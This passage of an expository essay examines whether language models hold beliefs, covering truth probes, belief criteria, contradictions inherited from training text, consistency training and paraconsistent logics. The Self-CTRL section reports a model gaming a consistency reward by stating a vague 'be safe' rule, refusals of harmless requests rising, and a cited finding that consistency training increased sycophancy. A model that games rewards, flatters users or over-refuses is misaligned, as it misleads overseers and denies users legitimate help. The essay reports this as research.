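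At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. The early activations apparently register whether the city and country match, and later layers combine this with "not". Someone measuring layer 7 would find that the model "believes" many statements along with their negations, but the model resolves this contradiction before it answers.

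Probing too early a layer can't explain the failure on LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of its last nine layers. Compared with the newer study, they used an older model, more varied statements and probes with many more parameters, and any of these differences may have mattered. The newer result also comes from small models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters.

The truth direction also changes when the model has to answer a question. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement turned the direction almost at right angles to the old one. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore not work when the model is answering, which is a reason to train probes on questions when studying contradictory answers. Adding the question also seemed to help probes transfer between topics. With it, a probe trained on one-step sums, such as "37 +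 15 = 52", ranked every true statement about cities above every false one.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that, at some places in the network, a probe's reading of a statement depends on related sentences that come before it. Beliefs should respond to evidence, so some sensitivity of this kind is desirable. It also means that a reading from one session doesn't establish what the same model represents in another.

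Researchers disagree about how far a direction found on one task applies to others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and failed to transfer, and concludes that models probably have several incompatible geometries of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better transfer. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, probes trained on simple facts beat probes trained on the exam questions themselves. The two studies measured different things, since the first looked at whether the model's own answers were right and the second looked at statements given to the model. The MMLU result also doesn't show that the probes trained on simple facts were accurate, because the probes they beat may have been weak.

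### Four criteria, one probe

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a later paper by Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The city probe from the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B is a good test case because its results on several of the criteria are known.

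To meet the accuracy criterion, the readings must be mostly right on subjects where we'd expect the model to have true beliefs, because attributing beliefs to a model is only worthwhile if true beliefs help explain its success. The city probe easily meets this criterion, with an almost perfect score on new sentences.

Coherence in this sense covers both consistency and the rules of probability. The readings should also extend to negations and combinations of statements, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. The city probe does well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". However, an ordering score doesn't show whether the probe's probabilities follow the rules of probability. Only a betting test on them would settle that.

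The city probe does worst on uniformity, the requirement that one method of reading should work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a practical requirement, because an observer who needed a new direction for each subject couldn't learn anything about statements whose truth nobody knows. The probe's performance drops sharply on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", even though they are still about cities. The model may not have finished counting by this layer. But Poulis and colleagues trained another probe on these five-city sentences and it scored 0.82, so the layer does contain some information about the answer, in a different direction. That direction could be a second representation of truth, or a feature that happens to accompany truth in these sentences.

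The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text, and reading activations alone can't establish this. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, so it remains open whether the models use the representation their probe detects. Marks and Tegmark tested use by intervening. They asked a model whether a statement was true, changed the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side partway through the computation, and checked whether the probabilities of answering "true" and "false" moved accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a harder test, in which pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" leads the model to recommend a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. This would show that the representation guides a decision, whereas a change in true-or-false answers could come from a feature that only controls which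 of the two words the model writes.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used linear probes to test all four criteria, both on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models met the accuracy criterion strongly, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data had directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Single heads gave the most encouraging results, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts.

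The result on use is the most important advance over the earlier probes because it addresses the worry about the uncle. The result on uniformity is weaker evidence, since training a probe on varied data will favour whatever direction works across that data, whether or not the model treats it as one thing. The moderate coherence suggests that the contradictions in models' answers don't come only from how models express their views. If a model had a perfectly coherent hidden view and the probe read it well, the score should have been higher, though an imperfect probe would also lower it.

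### Watching the bird before the feather

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a representation could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances guide action, cover many subjects and have to fit together to some extent, so a probe would detect them as readily as beliefs. But acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief should change with the evidence, so an observer has to watch behaviour in many situations to tell them apart.

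A probe trained in a single setting could also entirely miss fragmented belief, the idea that a person can hold different beliefs in different contexts. Friedman and Duede borrow their argument for studying what a model does from neuroscientists, who have argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals across the whole body. They learned that prey produce narrow signals only when they watched the fish hunt, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, the equivalent is to vary the conversation, the instructions and the available tools, and see what it does. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a role, but not the largest one.

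The best reply is that behavioural evidence has gaps too. Goldstein and Levinstein, quoted by Friedman and Duede, say that behavioural evidence is much more limited for models than for people, while internal access to models is perfect. "Perfect" is an overstatement, because researchers can see every number in a model without knowing what most of them mean. Models that use tools and complete long tasks also now provide plenty of behaviour to study. But researchers can't tell a belief from a consistent misreport by looking at answers alone, and an internal reading might help them do so.

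The objection about acceptance also applies more to how researchers have used probes than to probes themselves. Researchers could read the activations while varying the stakes and the evidence, although Friedman and Duede are right that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. Their point about order still seems correct, since a direction in the activations is just a pattern in numbers until someone connects it to what the model does. The criterion of use already takes this into account.

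### Reading the codeine answers from inside

Suppose an observer has the weights of the codeine model, which over many sessions sometimes answers that codeine can cause dependence and sometimes that it can't. The observer trains a probe on questions about other medical facts, checks that the probe handles negation, and applies it in each session just before the model answers.

If the sessions use identical wording and the model answers immediately, the readings will also be identical, and the contradiction comes from random token sampling, not from two views.

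The probe might read "true" for every wording of a question, even when the model answers "no". The observer would then have reason to think that the model has one view and expresses it badly. Early work by Burns and colleagues gives some support to this possibility, as does a study by Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), who documented three kinds of disagreement between probes and outputs and found that the probes were often better calibrated where the outputs were uncertain. But a probe trained on correct labels can be more accurate than the model because of what it learned from the labels, so the observer should also shift the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes.

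If the internal reading instead matches the answer, "true" when the model answers "yes" and "false" when it answers "no", the wording has changed what the model represents as well as its reply. It would then be better to describe several views that depend on context than to look for one real view.

It is hardest to establish that the model has no view. The probe may give values near 0.5 or fail to transfer to codeine, but Poulis and colleagues caution that truth could be spread across the network or encoded in a way that a linear probe can't detect. If different methods repeatedly failed and the model's answers changed unpredictably, it would be more likely, though not proven, that the model has no view.

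Most people who rely on a model can't run these checks, because the developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights private. Outsiders can run them on open models, but they have to judge GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 by their answers or rely on the developers' own tests.

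## Where contradictions come from and what reduces them

Language models learn from the writing of many people who disagree with one another. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) argues that a model can acquire contradictions from these people even if each of them is consistent, because the majority's answers to different questions can still contradict one another.

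### Three consistent authors

Suppose three authors have written about codeine, and each has a view on three claims.

| | Codeine is an opioid (p) | If codeine is an opioid, it can cause dependence (if p then q) | Codeine can cause dependence (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Author 2 thinks that codeine is a harmless opioid, and Author 3 thinks that it isn't an opioid at all. Each of the three authors is consistent, but a majority accepts that codeine is an opioid, a majority accepts that if it is an opioid then it is harmful, and a majority denies that it is harmful. A model that answered every question with the majority view would give the same contradictory answers about codeine as the model with four sessions.

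Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' judgments, call this a discursive dilemma. It requires at least three claims that can't all be true, though any smaller group of them can. If two-thirds of the authors accept a claim and nobody abstains, only a third can accept its negation, so the two can't both have majority support. The dilemma could produce contradictions like the one about codeine, but not a "yes" to both a claim and its exact negation.

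Training a language model has an effect similar to holding a separate vote on each claim. It pushes the model to match how often words occur in its training text, so Betz and Richardson expected a model's confidence in a claim to follow the share of authors who present it as true. Ordinary training includes no step that checks one claim against another. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary by Betz's research group, describes answers acquired this way as hearsay.

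### 120 artificial societies

Betz and Richardson tested their explanation on texts by simulated authors whose beliefs they knew. They invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "taller than" and "shorter than" among 200 tennis players. Each author ranked some of the players by height and wrote texts from that ranking, including short arguments such as "2 is taller than 1, 9 is shorter than 1, 2 is taller than 9". Groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors wrote 120 collections of about 100,000 texts, and the researchers trained a new, small model on each collection.

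The researchers then hid the relation in a sentence and measured the probability that each model gave to "taller". When most authors had a view on two players, this probability was typically within 10 to 15 percentage points of the share of authors who agreed. When no author had stated a view, the researchers set the share at 0.5, and the models' probabilities were typically 34 to 44 points away from it. The models clearly favored one answer even in these cases, perhaps partly because they combined different authors' rankings.

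Betz and Richardson tested models on sets of three claims that can't all be true, such as "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1". They counted a violation when the two lowest of the three probabilities added up to more than 1. Some models had violations on one set in five. Models tended to have more violations when the combined votes of the authors who wrote their training texts also had more, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the explanation but leaves more than two-thirds of the variation between models unexplained.

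The researchers next tested whether the models could reduce their own contradictions. At each of 600 steps, a model received 200 sentences that it already rated as probable and wrote several continuations of each. A program kept the best-scoring texts, hid the relations in them, and trained the model to fill them in. For example, a model may be confident that 1 is taller than 2 and that 2 is taller than 3, but doubt that 1 is taller than 3. It has seen many arguments of this form, so after writing the first two sentences it will probably write the third. Training on that text raises its confidence in the third sentence. The models did sometimes write sentences that they rated as improbable.

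Betz and Richardson compare this to reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls proposed for revising beliefs step by step until they support one another. Among models trained on texts by 15 authors with diverse views, who compared only players close in their rankings, the share of violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. Overconfident models became much less definite at first but then grew more definite again, so the improvement didn't come from probabilities settling near 0.5.

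This is early work on small models. The players in the artificial world have no true heights, so the experiment can't show whether self-training made the models more accurate. If three claims form a circle, reversing any one of them restores consistency, and the model's own arguments don't show which one is false.

Betz and Richardson leave open how much of the inconsistency in ordinary language models comes from disagreement among the people who wrote the training text. One of their examples suggests that some of it has another source. XLM-RoBERTa, a model from 2019, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Hardly any writer places Paris north of Warsaw, so a model that accurately reflected writers' opinions should not have given that answer.

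### The same claim in two styles

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes how disagreement in the training text could lead a model to contradict itself about a single claim. Suppose half of the text comes from an author who accepts the claim and half from one who rejects it, and they write in different styles. If the style of a question indicates a 70% chance that the first author wrote it, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7. For a question in the other style, it will give 0.3. A bettor could then buy a bet on the claim at 0.3, sell the same bet at 0.7 and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

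A model that predicts text is correct to use style, because style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's choice between "yes or no?" and "true or false?" is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy concludes that more data or a larger model wouldn't remove the conflict, because ordinary training never compares the answers to two versions of a question. The argument is sound for the idealised case, but companies then train their assistants further, which could reduce the effect. Potash's most recent models were nearly coherent across sessions, at least when the prompt contained all the evidence.

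Dragonevskiy looked for the effect in four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. When all the questions had the same format, typical incoherence was between 0 and 0.024, measured as sure profit per unit staked. This was so low that, under a rule he had set in advance, he should have abandoned the project. He continued after finding that asking about the same claim in two formats gave average profits of 0.02 to 0.15. In the largest model, the conflicts were mostly about mountain heights and river lengths, with almost none about capital cities.

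These results come from a single-author preprint without outside peer review, and the author kept the advance rules in his own files. He does report the tests he failed.

### Repairs outside the model

Researchers can leave a model as it is and correct its answers afterwards. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored a model's answers in a separate memory, together with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Every answer and every rule had a weight, and a program called a constraint solver chose the set of answers that minimized the total weight of the original answers changed and the rules broken.

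To illustrate with invented weights, the solver might start with the codeine model's answers "codeine is an opioid" at 0.95 and "codeine cannot cause dependence" at 0.6, and the rule "if X is an opioid, X can cause dependence" at 0.9. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.9. Withdrawing the first answer has a penalty of 0.95 and reversing the second has a penalty of 0.6, so the solver reverses the second. If the model had been more confident in its error, at 0.97, the solver would have wrongly kept both answers, because breaking the rule would have had the smallest penalty.

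The system also added the model's earlier answers to the prompt. The model answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, but "no" when the prompt began by stating that swallows are not fish. Other researchers got a similar improvement by asking related questions together, but here a program picks which beliefs to include. Kassner and colleagues tested both methods on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules, and report that accuracy and consistency both rose as the memory grew. They contrast this with earlier attempts to retrain models for consistency, which brought little or no gain in accuracy. ConCoRD (2022), by Eric Mitchell and colleagues, also enforced consistency when a model produced its answers instead of through training.

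Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always reduces total squared error, one measure of accuracy. For example, a forecast of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain becomes 0.6 and 0.4. If it rains, the error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it doesn't, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. In either case, the error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.02 here. Joel Predd and colleagues established the underlying result in 2009, and Dragonevskiy extends it to partial repairs that enforce only some of the coherence rules.

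The guarantee covers squared error, not accuracy, which counts the answers on the right side of 0.5. Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's probabilities for 412 claims in this way, without any training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when he reconciled a claim with its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when he reconciled two versions of one claim. Accuracy can fall because averaging a right answer with a more confident wrong one makes both answers wrong.

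None of these repairs changes the weights, so a user who asks the model directly will still get the old answers. The memory in BeliefBank describes what the combined system is committed to, and is of little use for predicting the model itself. Someone who only needs a reliable list of facts may not mind, if they have the rules.

### Rewarding agreement

Retraining can change the answers that every user gets. Ordinary training scores a model's answers one at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a score for sets of related answers, for example by maximising

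L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L measures how well the model does on individual questions. The function φ is 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't, E is the average over many sets, and λ sets how much consistency counts. A developer can compute φ without knowing the right answers. Pres and colleagues argue that it is often easier to judge whether two answers agree than to write the correct one.

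The choice of φ matters because a model can satisfy the rules it trains on and still break others. Calanzone and colleagues (2024) trained models to be consistent with a fixed list of facts and rules. Andrews suggests using the size of the best Dutch book as the penalty, since it covers every rule of probability, and having a second model search for questions that expose new conflicts. He ran no training experiments, but he cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) on forecast outcomes reduced incoherence without targeting it. Since true answers can't contradict each other, training for accuracy should remove some contradictions.

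Dragonevskiy ran the experiment in September 2026 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Every run trained the model on true and false claims. Some runs added a penalty equal to the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a claim and its negation, or from one claim in two formats. In a second round he also added a truth term, which penalised the distance between the model's probability and the right answer on claims whose truth he knew. The table gives results on new material, averaged over several runs. The chain questions require the model to combine facts given in the prompt, such as who is older than whom.

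| Training | Sure profit, claim and negation | Sure profit, two formats | Facts right | Chain questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only (4 runs) | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and betting penalty (4 runs) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second round (10 runs) | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, betting penalty and truth term (10 runs) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

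The penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between a claim and its negation and roughly halved the conflict between formats. When combined with the truth term, it did not measurably reduce accuracy on facts, and the gain of about two points is within the variation between runs. The large rise in accuracy from 55% came from training on facts, which did not improve coherence by itself.

Training with the truth term but without the betting penalty reduced the conflict over negation from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce the conflict between formats, so the betting penalty accounts for the improvement across formats. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the full method reduced the conflict between formats from 0.125 to 0.061. Accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% for the model trained only on facts.

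The training made the model more coherent on some rules it didn't cover, but not on others. The model improved on chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C", but in the first round its errors on conjunctions stayed at about 0.07. Training a model on negation therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers about codeine, where the conflict is between a general rule and its application.

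### Coherent, wrong or vague

Coherent answers can still be wrong, so rewarding consistency may produce a model that is consistently mistaken. The table's third row shows this risk. The 70% average on chain questions comes from four runs, of which one matched the models trained on facts alone and two were no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that some models had moved every probability to 0.5, which is coherent but useless. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

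The guarantee about small corrections doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when each answer moves to the nearest coherent position. Training can move all the answers a long way, and any coherent set of answers satisfies the penalty equally well. Adding the truth term fixed most of the failures. Eight of the ten runs in the second round met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. He also saved the best version of the model from each run, which may have helped. The same settings failed on a model with 7 billion weights, where one run in four fell to 51% on facts, but a small follow-up with adjusted settings had no such failures.

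Vagueness is harder to rule out when the answers are sentences. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B so that its description of its own behaviour would match what it did. The model stated a rule for handling a kind of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately answered a request of that kind. A panel of language-model judges scored whether the two matched. In early attempts, the model learned to state that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. No response clearly violates that rule, but a reader can't tell from it which requests the model will refuse.

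The researchers changed the reward to discourage this. They required the model to state what it would and wouldn't write, and gave the judges conflicting ethical views so that a vague rule would split the panel. Another model used the stated rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. When the researchers trained only the descriptions, the share of these requests that Llama refused rose from 36% to 92%, and it still answered 99% of the requests that the rules permitted.

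Training the behaviour to fit the descriptions cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. In both versions, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions stayed within about two points of its original 62%. With Self-CTRL, the model's descriptions became much better guides to its behaviour, which bears on whether an observer can use what a model states. Self-CTRL doesn't test whether a model's factual claims agree with each other.

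Pres, Li and colleagues warn that models may also avoid contradiction by becoming too cautious to commit to an answer. They recommend combining the consistency score with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. Consistency training can also reinforce bad habits. In a 2026 study they cite, by Africa and Mani, it made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user's beliefs.

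A model that has had no such training can also score high on coherence because it is overconfident. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-weight model was almost perfectly coherent within one format, but it was also close to certain about nearly everything, including claims about invented things, to which it should have assigned 0.5. The 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3 didn't do this, so the pattern may be specific to the Qwen family rather than common to larger models.

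Removing contradictions can also remove a sign that a model is unsure. Dragonevskiy thinks the 7-billion-weight model was unsure about mountains and rivers. Training could make its answers about them consistent without teaching it how high any mountain is. An observer would then see equally consistent answers about mountains and capitals, and would need outside facts to tell which to trust.

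## Logics that contain a contradiction, and a test on a language model

People who use a model usually can't retrain it and often don't know which of its conflicting answers is wrong, but they still have to draw conclusions from those answers. Classical logic doesn't help because it allows any conclusion to follow from a contradiction. Paraconsistent logics drop this rule, which is called explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats paraconsistency as a property of some logics, and these logics give up different steps of ordinary reasoning to achieve it.

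We can compare these logics on the four answers from the codeine example: codeine is an opioid, all opioids can cause dependence, codeine cannot cause dependence, and Paris is in France. To keep the logic simple, we can read the second answer as "if codeine is an opioid, it can cause dependence". None of the logics below allows the conclusion that Paris is in Spain, but they differ on what the observer may conclude about codeine, which matters more to a patient.

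### Claims that are both true and false

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer should reason with incomplete or inconsistent information. For each claim, the computer records separately whether any source has affirmed it and whether any source has denied it. This gives four possible results: affirmed only, denied only, both, or neither.

| Has a source affirmed it? | Has a source denied it? | Value |
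|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | both (a glut) |
| no | no | neither (a gap) |

If the model answers in one session that codeine can cause dependence and in another that it can't, the claim has the value "both". If it answers "I can't confirm that" in every session, the value is "neither".

J. Michael Dunn's rules assign truth and falsity to compound claims separately. "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false. These rules give the following tables.

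| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
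| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

The strangest entry is the conjunction of "both" and "neither", which is just "false". A source has denied one conjunct, which is enough to make the conjunction false, but no source has affirmed the other, so the conjunction isn't also true.

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, from 1979, uses the same tables without "neither". In both logics, a conclusion follows from premises if it is at least true (either "true" or "both") whenever all the premises are at least true. "If A then B" means "not A, or B".

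For the first answer to be at least true, "codeine is an opioid" must be "true" or "both". For the third to be at least true, "codeine can cause dependence" must be "false" or "both". Together with the second answer, that leaves three possibilities.

| Codeine is an opioid | Codeine can cause dependence | If codeine is an opioid, it can cause dependence |
|---|---|---|
| true | both | both |
| both | both | both |
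| both | false | both |

"Paris is in France" follows from the answers because it is one of them, but "Paris is in Spain" doesn't, because it can be plainly false in all three rows. Belnap's four values give the same result, since neither claim about codeine can be a gap when sources have affirmed or denied it.

The proof of explosion fails at its last step, which the Cologne logicians rejected. That step goes from "codeine can cause dependence, or Paris is in Spain" and "codeine cannot cause dependence" to "Paris is in Spain". If sources have both affirmed and denied that codeine can cause dependence, the affirmation alone makes the "or" sentence true, so the denial gives us no reason to conclude that Paris is in Spain.

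An earlier step, modus ponens, is also invalid in the Logic of Paradox. This rule takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". In the last row of the table, "codeine is an opioid" and the conditional are both at least true, but "codeine can cause dependence" is only false. In this example, the logic prevents explosion by blocking the true conclusion that codeine can cause dependence. The observer can still draw the false conclusion that it can't, because the model said so.

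Modus ponens also fails for claims about Paris. From "Paris is in France" and "if Paris is in France, it is in Europe", it no longer follows that Paris is in Europe, since the first claim could in principle be a glut. An observer with no reason to doubt the model's geography would give up many such inferences for no benefit.

Logicians have several ways to recover these inferences. One is to add a stronger conditional that obeys modus ponens, as the relevant logics of Alan Anderson and Belnap do. With such a conditional, the codeine answers imply that codeine can cause dependence. That claim then becomes a glut, but "Paris is in Spain" still doesn't follow. Some logics in the Brazilian tradition that Newton da Costa began use a symbol to mark a claim as consistent, and explosion applies only to marked claims. An observer could mark the claims about Paris and reason about them classically.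 But if the observer marked the claim about dependence by mistake, "Paris is in Spain" would follow again.

Diderik Batens's adaptive logics treat every claim as consistent until there is evidence against it. The observer first infers that codeine can cause dependence, then notices the conflict with the third answer and withdraws the inference. "Paris is in Europe" stands, because nothing conflicts with it. A sensible person would handle the answers in much the same way. Conclusions are provisional, since a later step can overturn an earlier one even when the model has given no new answers.

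Priest also defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, but an observer can use his logic without accepting that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the values can also represent what someone is committed to. Codeine either can or can't cause dependence, but an observer can still assign "both" to the claim that it can, which need only mean that the model has affirmed and denied the claim.

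### Splitting the answers into consistent sets

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to keep classical logic but apply it only to consistent parts of the information. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of claims that would become inconsistent if we added any of the remaining ones. The four codeine answers have three maximal consistent subsets.

- Answers 1, 2 and 4, from which it follows that codeine can cause dependence.
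- Answers 1, 3 and 4, from which it follows that the second answer is false.
- Answers 2, 3 and 4, from which it follows that codeine is not an opioid.

"Paris is in France" belongs to all three subsets, and "Paris is in Spain" follows from none of them. What follows about codeine depends on how many subsets have to agree. If a claim only has to follow from one subset, the observer may conclude that codeine can cause dependence and may also conclude that it can't, but may not combine the two into one contradictory claim. They may also conclude that codeine is not an opioid, which no session said. If a claim has to follow from every subset, the observer can conclude that Paris is in France and that at least two of the three codeine answers are true, but not whether codeine is an opioid or whether it can cause dependence.

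Taking a majority vote of the subsets doesn't solve this. One subset implies that codeine can cause dependence and two imply that it can't, so the vote favours the false answer. This happens because each subset leaves out one of the three conflicting answers, so each answer appears in two subsets, whether it is true or not.

To choose between the subsets, the observer needs a reason to trust some answers more than others. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, a rewording of a 1992 paper, ranks premises by reliability. His method starts with the most reliable premise and works down the list, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. One of his examples has the same form as the codeine answers, with the third premise ranked below the first two. The method drops the third premise, so for the codeine answers it would conclude that codeine can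 cause dependence. If some premises aren't ranked against each other, Roos considers every order that fits the known rankings and accepts only the conclusions that hold in all of them.

An observer might rank a model's answers by how often it repeats them in fresh sessions. If the model denied dependence in 55 of 100 sessions and gave each of the other answers in 98, the observer would drop the denial. This method would work well for accidental slips but badly for settled errors, which make up most of GPT-OSS-120B's errors. BeliefBank's solver has the same weakness.

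The subset method also depends on how the information is divided into claims. Suppose one session had answered "Codeine cannot cause dependence, and Paris is in France" in place of the third and fourth answers. The observer would have to keep or drop the whole sentence. The subset containing only the first two answers would include nothing about Paris, so "Paris is in France" would no longer follow from every subset. In the Logic of Paradox it would still follow, because both parts of a true conjunction are true.

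Another problem is the number of subsets. Ten unrelated conflicts, each among three answers, would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 maximal consistent subsets. A program can often avoid listing them all, but an observer with thousands of answers can't check them by hand as we just did.

### Answers that the observer may not join

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski developed the first formal paraconsistent logic in 1948. In *Jaśkowski's Discovery and Various Ways to Master Contradictions*, Fazio, Jarmużek and colleagues (2025) say that his students and their successors built the world's first school of paraconsistency. Jaśkowski's logic models a discussion in which each participant may be consistent while disagreeing with the others. A claim holds in the discussion if it is true according to at least one participant.

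Jaśkowski's logic fits separate sessions unusually well because we can treat each session as a participant in a discussion, much as Chalmers would treat the threads as separate quasi-believers. If one participant says that codeine can cause dependence and another says it can't, both claims hold in the discussion, but "codeine can and cannot cause dependence" doesn't, because no consistent participant accepts it. The logic therefore rejects adjunction, the rule that lets us join any two accepted claims with "and".

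When we apply this logic to the codeine answers, the proof of explosion stops at its first step. The session that called codeine an opioid might not accept that opioids cause dependence, and the session that accepted the general claim might not think that codeine is an opioid. No participant has to accept both claims, so neither "codeine can cause dependence" nor "Paris is in Spain" follows.

Modus ponens fails here because the two premises might come from different participants, whereas in the Logic of Paradox it fails because a premise might be false as well as true. To deal with this, Jaśkowski added another kind of conditional, meaning roughly "if some participant says A, then B". If we read the second answer this way, one session's statement that codeine is an opioid is enough for the conclusion about dependence to hold. The denial still holds too, but the observer can't conjoin it with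 the conclusion, so there is still no explosion.

Without adjunction, the observer also can't combine harmless claims, such as "codeine is an opioid" from one session and "Paris is in France" from another. Many useful conclusions depend on two answers, so an observer who never combined answers from separate sessions could learn little beyond what each answer implies by itself. Rescher and Manor's method is less strict because it joins claims as long as they are consistent. Jaśkowski's logic doesn't help when a single sentence contradicts itself, since any claim still follows from "A and not A".

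The table shows what each method allows the observer to conclude from the four answers, using the ordinary conditional throughout.

| Does it follow? | Classical logic | Logic of Paradox | At least one consistent subset | Every consistent subset | Jaśkowski's logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeine is an opioid | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Codeine can cause dependence | yes | no | yes | no | no |
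| Codeine cannot cause dependence | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Codeine is an opioid and Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | yes | no | no | no | no |

Only the strictest method, which requires every subset to agree, removes the false claim that codeine cannot cause dependence, but it also removes the true claim that codeine is an opioid. None of the methods identifies which answer is false, because the four answers contain no information about that.

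The logicians Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch used consistent parts to measure inconsistency. The level of a set of claims is the smallest number of consistent groups we can divide it into. A consistent set has level 1. The codeine answers have level 2, because we can put the third answer in its own group. The model that always answers "yes" would also affirm "Paris is in Spain and Paris is not in Spain", which can't go in any consistent group, so its answers have no finite level. The measure therefore distinguishes two models that have the same belief set in classical logic. It is crude, though, because a thousand claims and their negations can also have level 2.

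### Asking a model to verify and to refute

To apply a logic like Belnap's to a language model, an observer needs a way to find the value of each claim. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026; shorter version 2025) do this by asking the model two questions. One asks whether the model can verify the claim, and the reply must end with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The other asks whether it can refute the claim, and the reply must end with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". They ask each question three times and take the majority answer.

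A claim counts as true if the model can verify but not refute it, and as false if the model can refute but not verify it. If the model can do both, the claim is a glut, and if it can do neither, the claim is a gap. This avoids two problems with counting yes-or-no answers. The model may misread "not", and its "no" may only mean "I can't confirm that".

One of their examples is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model could not verify it, because people had reached the Americas long before, and could not refute it, because the claim is accurate from the viewpoint of European exploration. The reply included the relevant facts, which suggests that the gap came from the ambiguity of "discovered" rather than from incompleteness in the model's knowledge, as Allen and colleagues describe it.

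The test used two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. One set came from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions written by experts, and the other from SimpleQA, which covers general facts. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged the answers under three styles of prompt. Each model also judged the same answers with a single true-or-false question.

The researchers scored these judgements by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying incorrect ones. They left gluts and gaps out of the score. Coverage is the share of items that got a definite verdict.

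| Questions | Models | Score with paired questions | Coverage with paired questions | Score with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
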